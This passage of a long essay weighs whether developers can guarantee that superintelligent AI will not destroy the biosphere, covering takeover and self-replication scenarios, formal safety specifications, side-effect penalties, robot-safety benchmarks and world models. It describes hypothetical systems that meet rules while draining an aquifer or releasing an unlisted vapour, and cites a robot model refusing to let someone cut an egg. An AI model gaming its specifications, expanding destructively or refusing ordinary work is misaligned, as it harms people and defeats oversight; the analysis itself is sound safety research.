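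Heat would limit how fast the self-replicating machines Freitas thinks likely could consume the biosphere. Building a kilogram of them would release about 100 megajoules, five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. Half of the machines would be built in the last doubling, so about half of the heat would be released then. If that doubling took 100 seconds, the living matter would burn before the machines could use it. The last doubling would have to take about 12 days to keep the planet below the boiling point of water. If the machines warmed the planet by only about 4 degrees, they would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere.

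Freitas chose 4 degrees because he thought climate monitoring would detect that much warming immediately. Faster machines would be hotter and easier to spot. Machines slow enough that their heat went unnoticed would need many years to destroy the biosphere, and they would have to destroy between 0.4% and 10% of living matter each year to outpace regrowth. He therefore recommends watching the Earth's surface with infrared satellites and sampling soil, sea and air for the machines themselves.

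His least reassuring case is a machine that floats in the air, runs on sunlight, and builds copies of itself from carbon dioxide and other gases. Within two days, such machines could multiply enough to block out the Sun. Instruments can detect a 1% loss of sunlight, but darkness would follow only three and a half hours later. Sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone can build such machines. Nobody has made a general-purpose machine that assembles products atom by atom, and some researchers, including the chemist Richard Smalley, have doubted that it is possible. Freitas writes that machines able to eat the whole biosphere "will not be easy to build" and are very unlikely to arise by accident. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to double and can digest only certain foods, whereas these machines would have to digest nearly everything.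 A shortage of sulphur could slow some designs by a factor of up to 41. Avoiding the heat limit would take methods about a thousand times more energy-efficient, and Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

These doubts support the developer's guarantee less than they seem to. The difficulties human engineers face are weak evidence about what a superintelligent system could never do. The heat limit is stronger evidence because it follows from physics, but it limits only the speed of the destruction, not its final extent. Early detection helps only if someone can then stop the machines. Freitas assumes that the defenders' technology is as good as the attacker's, but people facing a superintelligent system might not have such technology. The extra heat would also be harder to notice if the system's ordinary factories were already warming the planet.

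### Why a system might leave Earth alone

One hopeful argument is that a system would go to space instead of using Earth's resources, because space offers far more energy and material. Zhu and Zhu favour moving data centres into orbit to keep their heat away from the biosphere, though they warn that cooling them would take radiators several square kilometres in size and that the rocket launches would add heat. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that a system with collectors all around the Sun would lose only about one part in two billion of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth's light. But he argues that such a small loss doesn't mean the system would accept it, just as Bernard Arnault's fortune of $170 billion doesn't mean he would give you $77, an equally small share of his wealth.

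Soares adds that a system can use both the Sun and the biosphere, though the extra gain would be modest. By his rough estimate, burning everything alive on a square metre yields about ten times the energy of one day's sunlight there, so a system could collect the same amount from sunlight in ten days. Still, if the system places no value on living things, even a small gain is enough reason to burn them. The argument from space also has a timing problem, because the factories start out on Earth. For the argument to support a guarantee, the developer would have to show that heavy industry leaves before it does serious damage, and that the system has some reason not to use Earth too.

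A superintelligent system could protect the biosphere out of self-interest. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) gives the example of bees, which people could wipe out but protect because they pollinate crops. Self-interest guarantees protection only if the system permanently needs the living world and can't build a substitute that takes fewer resources. Soares notes that after cars replaced horses, people kept some because they liked having them around.

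Training on human writing could lead a system to care about living things, but the outcome would depend heavily on exactly what it cared about. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagines a system that wants to save the ecosystem and kills all humans to do it. Soares suggests that humans who decided to preserve the environment might still change it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals. A guarantee based on the system's values would need the system to value both people and the rest of the biosphere, in roughly their present form, and to keep valuing them as the system changed.

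Christiano and Greenblatt make the stronger argument that even very weak concern could be enough. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable for people would delay a system's expansion by about a month. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach, and that preserving only people would take even less. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and humanity already spends far more than that on many things most people hardly care about. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* agrees that preserving humanity would come to require relatively few resources, but adds that the systems must still be aligned enough to prevent human extinction when doing so takes almost none.

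The commenter on Greenblatt's post objects that a slight preference needn't receive a slight share of the budget. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit money on apples. A billionth of everything within reach might also be a galaxy, which is a lot to give up for a planet the system barely cares about. Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up that billionth. This answers the objection to his logic but leaves open whether a real system would care in this way. He guesses there is a roughly 70% chance that small motives exist and are enough to save most people from industrial expansion. That is far from a guarantee, and it covers only the survival of people, which would take fewer resources than preserving Earth.

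The estimate of a billionth also assumes that the system's goal is to spread across the universe. The developer's system may only have the goal of making products on Earth. In that case, preserving the biosphere by stopping at six doublings of energy use instead of twelve would mean giving up more than 98% of the system's possible output.

Competition could make preserving life on Earth a serious disadvantage, even for a system with plans beyond Earth. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover, because a head start of a few days could win one system a much larger share of all resources. Greenblatt also lists impatience and mistakes as reasons why a small motive to preserve life might fail. The fact that preservation takes few resources would therefore guarantee it only if the developer could show that its system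 is willing to give up those resources, can wait, doesn't make such mistakes, and has no rival that would gain by refusing to wait. The developer might find evidence for the first three by studying its own system, but the last depends on what other developers build.

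## Writing down what must never happen

Even if a developer could show that its system was patient, careful and free of rivals, the regulator would still need a written rule. The verifier checks the system only against the safety specification, so even a flawless proof doesn't cover anything the specification omits. For example, the warehouse robot must never touch a person while it is moving, but it could obey that rule and still knock over a shelf that crushed somebody.

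### From no rule to a complete one

The scale on which Dalrymple and colleagues grade safety specifications has eight levels, from the least protection to the most.

| Level | What the specification consists of | Use today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Basic training of language models on text |
| 1 | Human judges' intuitions about behaviour | Training chatbots on people's ratings |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | Written "constitutions" for chatbots and robots |
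| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | Collision avoidance, drones, medical devices |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of some terms, such as "person" | Research |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI systems assemble from parts people have checked | Proposals |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for broad properties, such as harm | Partial attempts on paper |
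| 7 | Everything people might want, in every situation | None |

Engineers routinely write formal rules for single machines, for example requiring a drone to stay inside a safe region or a robot arm's chance of hitting something to stay below a bound. Such rules are much harder to write for a system that does many different things in an open world. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so applying the rule requires a very detailed world model. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

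Developers can sometimes avoid a hard definition by writing a rule for the whole machine. Nobody can define in logic which camera images contain a pedestrian, but it is fairly easy to say that a car must not hit one. Developers can also try to learn the rule from people's behaviour, but however much data they collect, it will usually fit more than one rule. For example, a plant manager who never pumps more than a certain amount of water may be protecting a river or may be limited by a small pump.

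### Time and probability

Formal rules about behaviour often use temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added operators for time, such as "always" and "eventually". "Never a collision" becomes "always no collision". Probabilistic computation tree logic, one of the languages that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, adds an operator for probabilities. If F means "at some point", the rule that an injury within one year has a probability of at most one in a thousand is:

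P≤0.001 [F≤1 year injury]

A single injury breaks the rule "the plant never injures anyone", but no observation can show that the rule "the plant eventually cleans up the spill" has been broken, because the plant might still do it tomorrow. A regulator should therefore insist on a deadline. Dalrymple and colleagues also exclude unlimited scores, such as "as much public health as possible". A system must be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more.

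The notation makes "within one year" precise, but someone still has to define "injury" in terms of the world model. Computability theory addresses the separate question of whether an algorithm can always check a "never" rule.

### A steel plant that obeys its rules

Suppose robots run a steel plant under two rules. The probability that a machine injures anyone on the site must be at most one in a thousand per year, and emissions of dust, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides must always stay below fixed limits. The developer has a correct proof that both rules will be met.

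The plant makes 4 million tonnes of steel a year and uses 2.5 cubic metres of groundwater per tonne, or 10 million cubic metres a year. Rain replaces 4 million of that. (These numbers are invented.) If the aquifer holds 120 million cubic metres, it will be empty in 20 years and the nearby town's wells will be dry, even though the plant will have obeyed both rules throughout. The rules may even make things worse, because one way to clean chimney gases is to wash them, which takes more water.

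The plant also has to keep its sulphur dioxide below the limit. The system finds that the cheapest way is to use a new additive that binds the sulphur into a different compound, which leaves the chimney as a vapour. No chemist has tested this compound, and it isn't on the list, so the plant is allowed to release any amount of it.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Four listed pollutants may be a good guide to how clean an ordinary steel plant is, because its engineers choose from a few known processes. They are a much worse guide for a system that can invent thousands of new processes and picks the cheapest one that passes, so the list gives less protection as the system becomes more capable.

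The regulator could repair the rules in three ways:

- The plant may pump no more water than the rain replaces.
- A list of permitted substances replaces the list of restricted ones, and anything else that leaves the site must be below the smallest amount that instruments can detect.
- The injury rule covers everyone, on or off the site, and includes illness that appears years later.

This is a big improvement, and it rules out both of the plans above. But the rain that soaked into the aquifer used to flow out through springs that fed a river. If the plant pumps out as much water as the rain puts in, the aquifer eventually settles at a lower level, and the springs and the river dry up. The plant may also still release small amounts of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone in sunlight after they leave the chimney. Some poison might be dangerous in amounts too small to detect. The plant could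 also buy its ore from a mine that drains an aquifer in another valley. And if the system builds a thousand such plants, each can stay within its limits while their total emissions change the climate.

The regulator could write a rule for each of these too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help by criticising proposed specifications and finding cases where two of them give different answers. This would probably catch the river case. But the developer would need to know that the AI critics had found every gap a superintelligent system could find, and nobody knows how to show that.

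### Defining harm itself

The developer could try to define harm in general instead of adding harms one at a time. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) does this with causal models, sets of equations that describe how some variables determine others. One variable is the outcome for a person. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for that person. The default utility is roughly what the person could normally expect. An event harms the person if it causes an outcome with less than the default utility and some alternative to the event could have led to a better outcome.

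Under the simplest test of causation, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test can give the wrong answer when there are backup causes. Suppose gas leaks from a furnace and kills a worker, but the leak also relieves the pressure on a rusty pipe that would otherwise have burst and killed the same worker. The worker would have died even without the leak, so the leak fails the test. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three authors, contains a broader test that allows other variables to be held at their actual values. If we remove the leak but keep the pipe from bursting, as it actually did not burst, the worker lives, so the leak caused the death.

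*Counterfactual harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition, which compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action. It criticises the other definition for letting people hold fixed any set of facts that makes an action count as harmful. For a safety rule, counting too many actions as harmful is better than counting too few, but a rule that forbade almost everything would be useless to a steel plant.

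A general definition of harm would cover the unlisted compound once it made someone ill, and the dry wells too. But someone would have to choose the default. If the water level has been falling for 50 years, is the town entitled to today's level or the original one? Someone would also have to supply the utilities, meaning how much each outcome is worth. People can say how much they mind losing their water, but a river or a species of moss can't, so someone else would have to decide what those are worth.

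### Comparing the plant with doing nothing

Side-effect measures penalise a system for changes that its task didn't require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits such penalties into a baseline state of the world and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it.

Relative reachability is based on how easily the system could still bring about each possible state of the world. If reaching a state would take N steps, its reachability is γ to the power of N, where γ is slightly less than 1. An unreachable state scores zero. The penalty is the average reachability lost compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because the reachability of every state with an intact vase falls to zero.

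Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorems, and others proposed a different measure, attainable utility preservation, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It looks at how well the system could pursue various other goals, called auxiliary goals. In one version, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also describes, the system maximises

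R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(s, a₀)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and a₀ is the baseline action, usually doing nothing. Qᵢ is the most reward the system could go on to collect if it pursued auxiliary goal i instead. A larger λ makes the system more cautious. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to supply the town with water, and Q is 10 if the plant does nothing now and 4 if it drains the wells. The penalty for draining them is then 0.6λ. The penalty counts increases in Q as well as decreases, so it also applies when the system gains power.

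Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated auxiliary goals led to cautious but effective behaviour. This is encouraging because it suggests that nobody has to think of the aquifer in advance. But the experiments used gridworlds, simulations about as complicated as a simple board game. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adds a method that adjusts λ during operation and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but such a limit is of little use for an outcome that can happen only once.

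One of several ways the baseline can go wrong is if it is the state of the world when the system started. This gives the system a reason to prevent any irreversible change, even one caused by other people. In Krakovna's test, a plate of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and a badly designed penalty gives the agent a reason to stop the person from eating it. A system running a steel plant with this baseline might try to stop the plant's neighbours from cutting down trees.

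The baseline could instead be what the world would look like now if the system had never acted. In another of Krakovna's tests, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. This baseline can give the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Similarly, a plant paid to capture a neighbour's poisonous gas might collect the payment and then release the gas.

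A common solution is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. As Flo explains in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, this removes both bad incentives but ignores delayed effects. If the plant has built a waste pond that will leak in ten years, the leak will also happen if the plant does nothing today, so the penalty gives it no reason to mend the pond.

The measure of deviation matters too. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that a good measure can weaken the bad incentives that a baseline creates. But one measure insensitive to the size of a change let the agent push a box irretrievably into a corner, whichever baseline it used. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* rewards the agent for keeping future tasks possible, but only tasks that would have been possible by default. The paper proves that this method avoids the incentive to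 interfere with others, provided nothing in the environment happens by chance.

"Doing nothing" may not have a clear meaning. Krakovna's slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list this as an open question, along with cases where doing nothing is bad, such as driving on a winding road. Another such case is running a furnace full of molten steel. If people came to depend on the system for food and electricity, doing nothing would be catastrophic, and a rule that only required the system to do no worse than nothing would permit almost anything.

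### Rules in ordinary language

The best-known rules for robots come from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*. A robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless that conflicts with the first rule, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. In the story, a robot called Speedy goes to fetch fuel on Mercury, senses danger near the fuel, and runs in circles, stuck between obeying and protecting itself. It breaks out of the loop only when a human deliberately walks into danger.

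Before language models, nobody could program rules written in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such rules work. A robot constitution is a list of rules that a developer puts in front of each request to the AI model controlling the robot. The team at Google DeepMind used models to edit pictures of ordinary scenes into dangerous ones, for example by adding a chainsaw to a table. Another model generated rules from these pictures, looked for a case in which a rule gave the wrong result, amended the rule, and repeated the process. For instance, a robot that must never injure a human would refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm.

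Their ASIMOV benchmark asks a model whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation and compares its answers with people's. The questions come from the edited pictures, from hospital injury reports, and from moral dilemmas, some of them out of science fiction. Each constitution also faced an "adversary" test, in which the model received an instruction to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. All these results are for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

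| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people | Agreement in the adversary test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The constitutions helped a lot when the model's own judgement was bad, but only slightly otherwise. The model without rules also had to answer a vaguer question, which put it at a disadvantage. The best constitution is about 300,000 characters long, the length of a short novel, so few people would check it. Even with that constitution, the model's judgements differed from people's about one time in eight in the ordinary test, which requires only a judgement and no action by the robot.

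*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the time picked the most likely injury from four options in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. They did worse with videos, where GPT-5's score was 40 percentage points lower. When given a robot's physical limits, such as the most it could lift, and asked to point to suitable objects in a picture, the models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

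A successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, followed in July 2026. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it tests whether a model in charge of a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks, and asks a human when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's new model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Even so, Google DeepMind (2026) tells users in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, points out that passing ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

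*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested six leading models on tasks with a robot arm, in simulation and in reality. The models caused harm, or a serious risk of it, in 9% to 77% of runs. The tasks were designed to be risky, so these aren't failure rates for everyday use. One model dropped a phone into a bowl of water. Zhu and colleagues point out that a formal rule against collisions wouldn't have prevented this, because a robot arm can put a phone in water without hitting anything.

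Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution is perfect, because nobody can foresee every situation or every consequence of an action. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that no finite specification can fully capture an ambiguous concept such as harm. This seems right, but a rule can prevent some harms without capturing the whole concept. The rule "The robot stays inside the fence" covers little of what people mean by harm, but it keeps the robot from hitting anyone outside. Young recommends physical limits of this sort, on a machine's speed, force and reach. They would work well for a robot arm, but they wouldn't stop the pump that drains the aquifer, because it needs little speed, force or reach to do so.

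### Whether people have to agree first

In one demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a model refused to allow someone to cut an egg because its constitution required it to avoid harming living things. The researchers didn't consider this a clear error, since some people do think it is wrong to eat eggs. People disagree much more about a steel plant. Some would accept a dry river in exchange for 5,000 jobs, and others think a river matters whether or not anyone uses it. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and those who bear the risk are often not those who benefit.

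The collective deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend would never produce a specification if people had to agree about eggs and rivers. A supporter of guarantees can reply that they don't have to, because a short list of catastrophes might be enough. Nearly everyone agrees that the system must not kill billions of people or make the planet uninhabitable, and people could go on arguing about everything else.

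Suppose the list has three entries. The system must not cause more than a million deaths in any year, warm the planet by more than half a degree, or reduce the oxygen in the air from 21% to below 20%. A system could then cause 900,000 deaths a year for a century, or 90 million deaths, without breaking a rule. It could also make life with robots so pleasant that people stopped having children, and humanity would die out without anyone being killed. The oxygen limit is nearly useless, because breaking it would require using up about 5% of the oxygen, and burning every living thing on Earth would use up less than 1%. A new pesticide could also wipe out most insects long before the system reached any of these limits.

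The regulator could add limits on total deaths, population decline and the loss of species. But these bring back some of the disagreements, such as whether a fall in births counts if people freely choose it, or how many beetle species the system may destroy. For simple prohibitions, the regulator can resolve such disagreements by adopting the strictest limit that anyone asks for. All the prohibitions can hold at once, since a system that nobody switches on breaks none of them. This stops working when people also require the system to act, as Asimov's first law does. If one country wants the system to cool the climate and another forbids it to alter the atmosphere, no system can satisfy both.

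The short list is still a good answer to the objection about values. People don't have to agree on what a river is worth to forbid the end of the biosphere, and the gaps in the three-entry list come mostly from careless drafting. Proving that a system will stay within such limits is the greater difficulty. A limit on warming covers every cause of warming, including ones nobody has thought of, but to prove that the system will obey it, the developer must work out how all the system's factories, mines and suppliers will affect the whole atmosphere. It is far easier to prove that one plant's pump will stay within a limit, but that limit protects only one aquifer.

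## Predicting what machines will do to the physical world

A limit on the plant's pump protects the aquifer only if the developer knows what pumping does to the water underground. That knowledge has to come from the world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues require to predict what would happen in the world if the AI system produced a given output. For the steel plant, the output might be a command to pump 20 cubic metres a minute for the next year, and the model would have to predict how far the water in the town's wells would fall.

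The model must also describe the world in enough detail to express the safety specification. If it covers only the robots' positions, the verifier can't use it to check whether a vapour from the chimney will make people ill. A coarser model, however, makes rules easier to state and check, though its predictions may be less accurate.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from W0 to W5, by how much safety each would give if it worked. For the pump and the aquifer, the levels might look like this:

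- W0: There is no world model. The developer trains the pump's controller by trial and error, and any assumptions about groundwater are hidden in the training data and the finished controller.
- W1: A neural network trained on old pumping records predicts the water level, but nobody can read how it does so.
- W2: A machine-learning system generates many possible causal models of the aquifer, with a probability for each. Hydrologists test it by checking that it gives enough weight to models they have published.
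- W3: Hydrologists check the causal models themselves, equation by equation. An AI system may still have written them.
- W4: Somebody proves that the aquifer model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, so that it leaves out nothing those laws allow.
- W5: There is no world model, because the rule holds in every possible world. For example, the control program never sends a command for more than 20 cubic metres a minute, whatever its sensors report.

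W5 is the top of the scale, but the rule in this example covers only commands. If a valve jams open, the aquifer drains even though the program still follows the rule. A rule that covers the water itself requires a model of the water.

One system can combine strong models of its own machinery with weaker models of society. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they know well. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that hand-written models can be accurate enough for the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, so machine learning would have to produce those models. Learned models tend to be confidently wrong in new situations, and a superintelligent system that kept inventing industrial processes would constantly create new situations. Language models could write the world model as a program that people can read, but the program would still have to predict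 accurately.

The paper's most ambitious example is an AI system that designs ways to stabilise the climate and proves that they won't damage the ecosystem. The paper describes the world model this system needs in one line, as "a model of complex climate dynamics under various intervention regimes". The developer with the factories would need a world model at least as good to guarantee that the biosphere survives.

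### Odds that nobody knows

If a type of valve has jammed 12 times in a million uses, the developer can estimate the probability that it will jam again. No such records exist for predicting whether a government will suddenly close a port or a particular worker will climb over a barrier. A Bayesian would still assign probabilities to these events, based on judgement, and revise them as evidence came in. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that nobody can responsibly express as a number. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both uncertainty that can be given a probability and Knightian uncertainty.

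The warehouse proof treated people's movements as Knightian uncertainty by allowing every path a person could walk. In general, the world model assigns each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check the rule for every combination of these behaviours.

Suppose a worker's chance of being injured by a robot is one in a million when waiting outside its barrier, one in 10,000 when reaching over it and one in 100 when climbing in. If workers wait outside 90% of the time, reach over 9% of the time and climb in 1% of the time, the overall chance is about one in 9,000. If nobody knows these frequencies, a verifier that doesn't guess them has to use one in 100, and the robot has to be much more cautious.

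The set of human actions considered also has to be the right size. If it leaves out something people actually do, such as sabotage, the guarantee doesn't apply when they do it. If it includes everything people could do, it includes nuclear war, and no system can pass, because millions might die whatever the robots did. The developer could try to count only the harm the system adds, but would then need to predict what people would have done without it.

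In a reply to Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), the mathematician Jobst Heitzig doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour or unique large-scale events such as existential risks. He favoured planning for the worst case. That seems right for a guarantee, since there is no past frequency of human extinction from which to estimate its probability.

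### How error adds up

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ looked fairly kind when each step was a day. But robots' controllers act many times a second. If each step is one second, and the world model is wrong with probability at most one in a million per step, a policy proved safe has these guarantees:

| Running time | Steps | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
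| One day | 86,400 | 92% |
| One week | 604,800 | 55% |
| 30 days | 2.6 million | 7% |
| One year | 31.5 million | 2 in 100 trillion |

An error rate of one in a million per second means an error about every 12 days, so the guarantee is worthless well before the end of the year. To keep the yearly chance of failure at 1%, the error rate ε must be about 0.01 divided by the 31.5 million seconds in a year, or 3 in 10 billion per second, which is roughly one error a century.

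The plant may still be unlikely to kill anyone within a month, because most errors in a world model do no harm and the formula gives only a lower limit on safety. But the developer can't show the regulator anything better without knowing which errors are harmless.

The formula suits errors that occur at random, such as a gust of wind stronger than the model allows for, but not mistaken facts. If the model wrongly treats the plant's new vapour as harmless, it is wrong from the first day onward. When there is a 1% chance of such a mistake, the developer can't honestly promise more than 99%, however short the run.

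Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Meanwhile, monitors look for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup controller takes over if they find any. A one-hour approval would have the 99.6% guarantee in the table, but 8,760 consecutive approvals would reduce the guarantee to the yearly figure unless the checks catch errors before they accumulate. The checks would quickly catch a wet warehouse floor, because the robot would brake less sharply than predicted, but they wouldn't catch a vapour that causes cancer after 20 years.

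### Dickson's case against the models

Dickson doubts that anyone will soon have good enough models for the dangers that matter most. One main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Its world model would have to connect molecular structure with disease.

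Dickson first objects that biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules from which to derive such a connection. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body together for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell of two billion atoms, which they chose for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for one year would take about a billion billion times as much computation, even if human cells were as simple as that one.

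One defender of the approach replied that a DNA machine can be safer without any of this. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens, which only requires recognising the forbidden sequences. This would be useful and much easier. But the list of sequences would have the same gap as the steel plant's list of pollutants, because a superintelligent system could design a pathogen that isn't on it.

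Even with perfect rules, predicting what a system will do requires knowing its starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't provide. Dickson objects that getting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and people still had to correct its errors by hand.

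A guarantee can still be true when data is missing if the developer assumes the worst about whatever nobody has measured, for instance by treating every untested compound as poisonous. But then the system can't release any untested compound, and larger gaps in the developer's knowledge rule out more actions.

Dickson concludes that guarantees will be rough and hold only for short periods, partly because of the history of self-driving cars. Their makers have spent heavily on safety and would profit enormously from a proof that their cars can't crash, but no car comes with one. Dickson adds that a proof can be relied on for a particular machine only if somebody has inspected that machine, down to the wiring, to confirm that it matches the one in the proof.

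### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro, also one of Dalrymple's coauthors, answered that the rules are better known than Dickson thinks. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience. These theories have passed every test at energies up to about 100 billion electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than ten electronvolts. The exceptions are places like black holes and the early universe, whose conditions do not occur in a steel plant. Engineers also have formal models of their own fields, backed by experiments.

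Another participant in the debate objected that nobody starts from these laws to predict how everyday things behave. A highly educated person who had only quantum field theory to work from, and had never seen water freeze, couldn't predict the strange kinds of ice that form under pressure. Scientists find the right simplifications by experiment, and use different ones for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors. A defender of Omohundro's view replied that physicists usually know what each simplification leaves out and can add it back when it matters.

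I don't think the disagreement about fundamental physics matters much here.

 Toxicologists don't lack a theory of quarks. They lack usable models of the liver, and data about livers.

Omohundro has a better answer to the worry about short periods, which is that we can learn some things about the future without simulating it step by step. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k with no friction, the total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, where v is the weight's speed and x is its distance from its rest position. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). If the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and the energy is one joule, we know without calculating the weight's path that it will always stay within 10 centimetres of its rest position.

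Some of the developer's problems have this form. If a factory gets all its energy through one 100-megawatt cable, its long-run average heat output can't exceed 100 megawatts. The developer can therefore limit waste heat without predicting the system's behaviour, as long as the system doesn't burn fuel or build another power source. Toxic emissions can't be limited this way, because no similar conservation law applies to poison.

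He also argues that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. To build something, an AI system would have to supply a proof that the design obeys the rules, and simple, trusted software would check the proof. This works best for things the engineer controls, and Omohundro focuses mainly on infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer hardware.

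A programmer in the same discussion, who likes such proofs, explained their limits. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is far harder to prove that its normal messages will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because the proof would have to cover every system the program might affect. The developer of the steel plant has the same problem. Engineers can redesign the pump to make it easy to verify, but they can't do that with the river or the people who drink from it, and the proof would have to cover them too.

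AI can now prove theorems at the level of someone with a doctorate, as experts cited by Omohundro expected it to by 2026. Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs, but expected it to help much less with measurement and with building the missing models. Dickson thought that only a superintelligent system might give that help, and that this would be too late. There might still be time if people could confine such a system while it worked on the models, but they would then have to check models written by the system they were worried about.

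### What a capable planner would show

Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general answer to the claim that the world is too complex to model. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system carries out complicated plans very reliably, so it must predict the world well. If AI can become that dangerous, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

The inference partly holds for deliberate plots, since a system can hardly rely on a plan whose results nobody could predict. But a plan to seize power would be catastrophic even if it worked only half the time, and a regulator can't use a safety model that unreliable.

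A planner can also choose steps with predictable results, watch what happens and correct its mistakes. It needs only one route that works, while the verifier has to account for every route to harm. Accidents require no planning, so the steel plant could poison the town even if no human or machine had predicted it.

Even where a good model exists, it may be only inside the system, in a form people can't read. So the argument shows at most that good models of some things are possible, which doesn't mean the developer has one.

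In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem. He would rather spend the time asking directly what people are worried about, and why it would or wouldn't happen. He is even blunter than Dickson about DNA machines. He says the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown, and that proving a sequence is safe for people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

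Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection and reply that it applies to every safety strategy, because all of them depend on beliefs about the world. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, which is a real advantage for the regulator. In the warehouse, moving the problem made it easier, since braking distances and walking speeds are simple to measure. Moving it may not make it any easier for the steel plant's effects on a whole region, and there Hatfield-Dodds seems to be right.

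### Keeping many theories at once

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another of Dalrymple's coauthors, has proposed a way to limit harm without first deciding which world model is correct. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this method to a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the evidence, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. If they vote on whether an action is dangerous, the member who is right may be outvoted, but if they always act on the most pessimistic prediction, they can never underestimate the danger.

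Since some theories are more plausible than others, the method drops the least plausible. It measures plausibility with Bayes' rule:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

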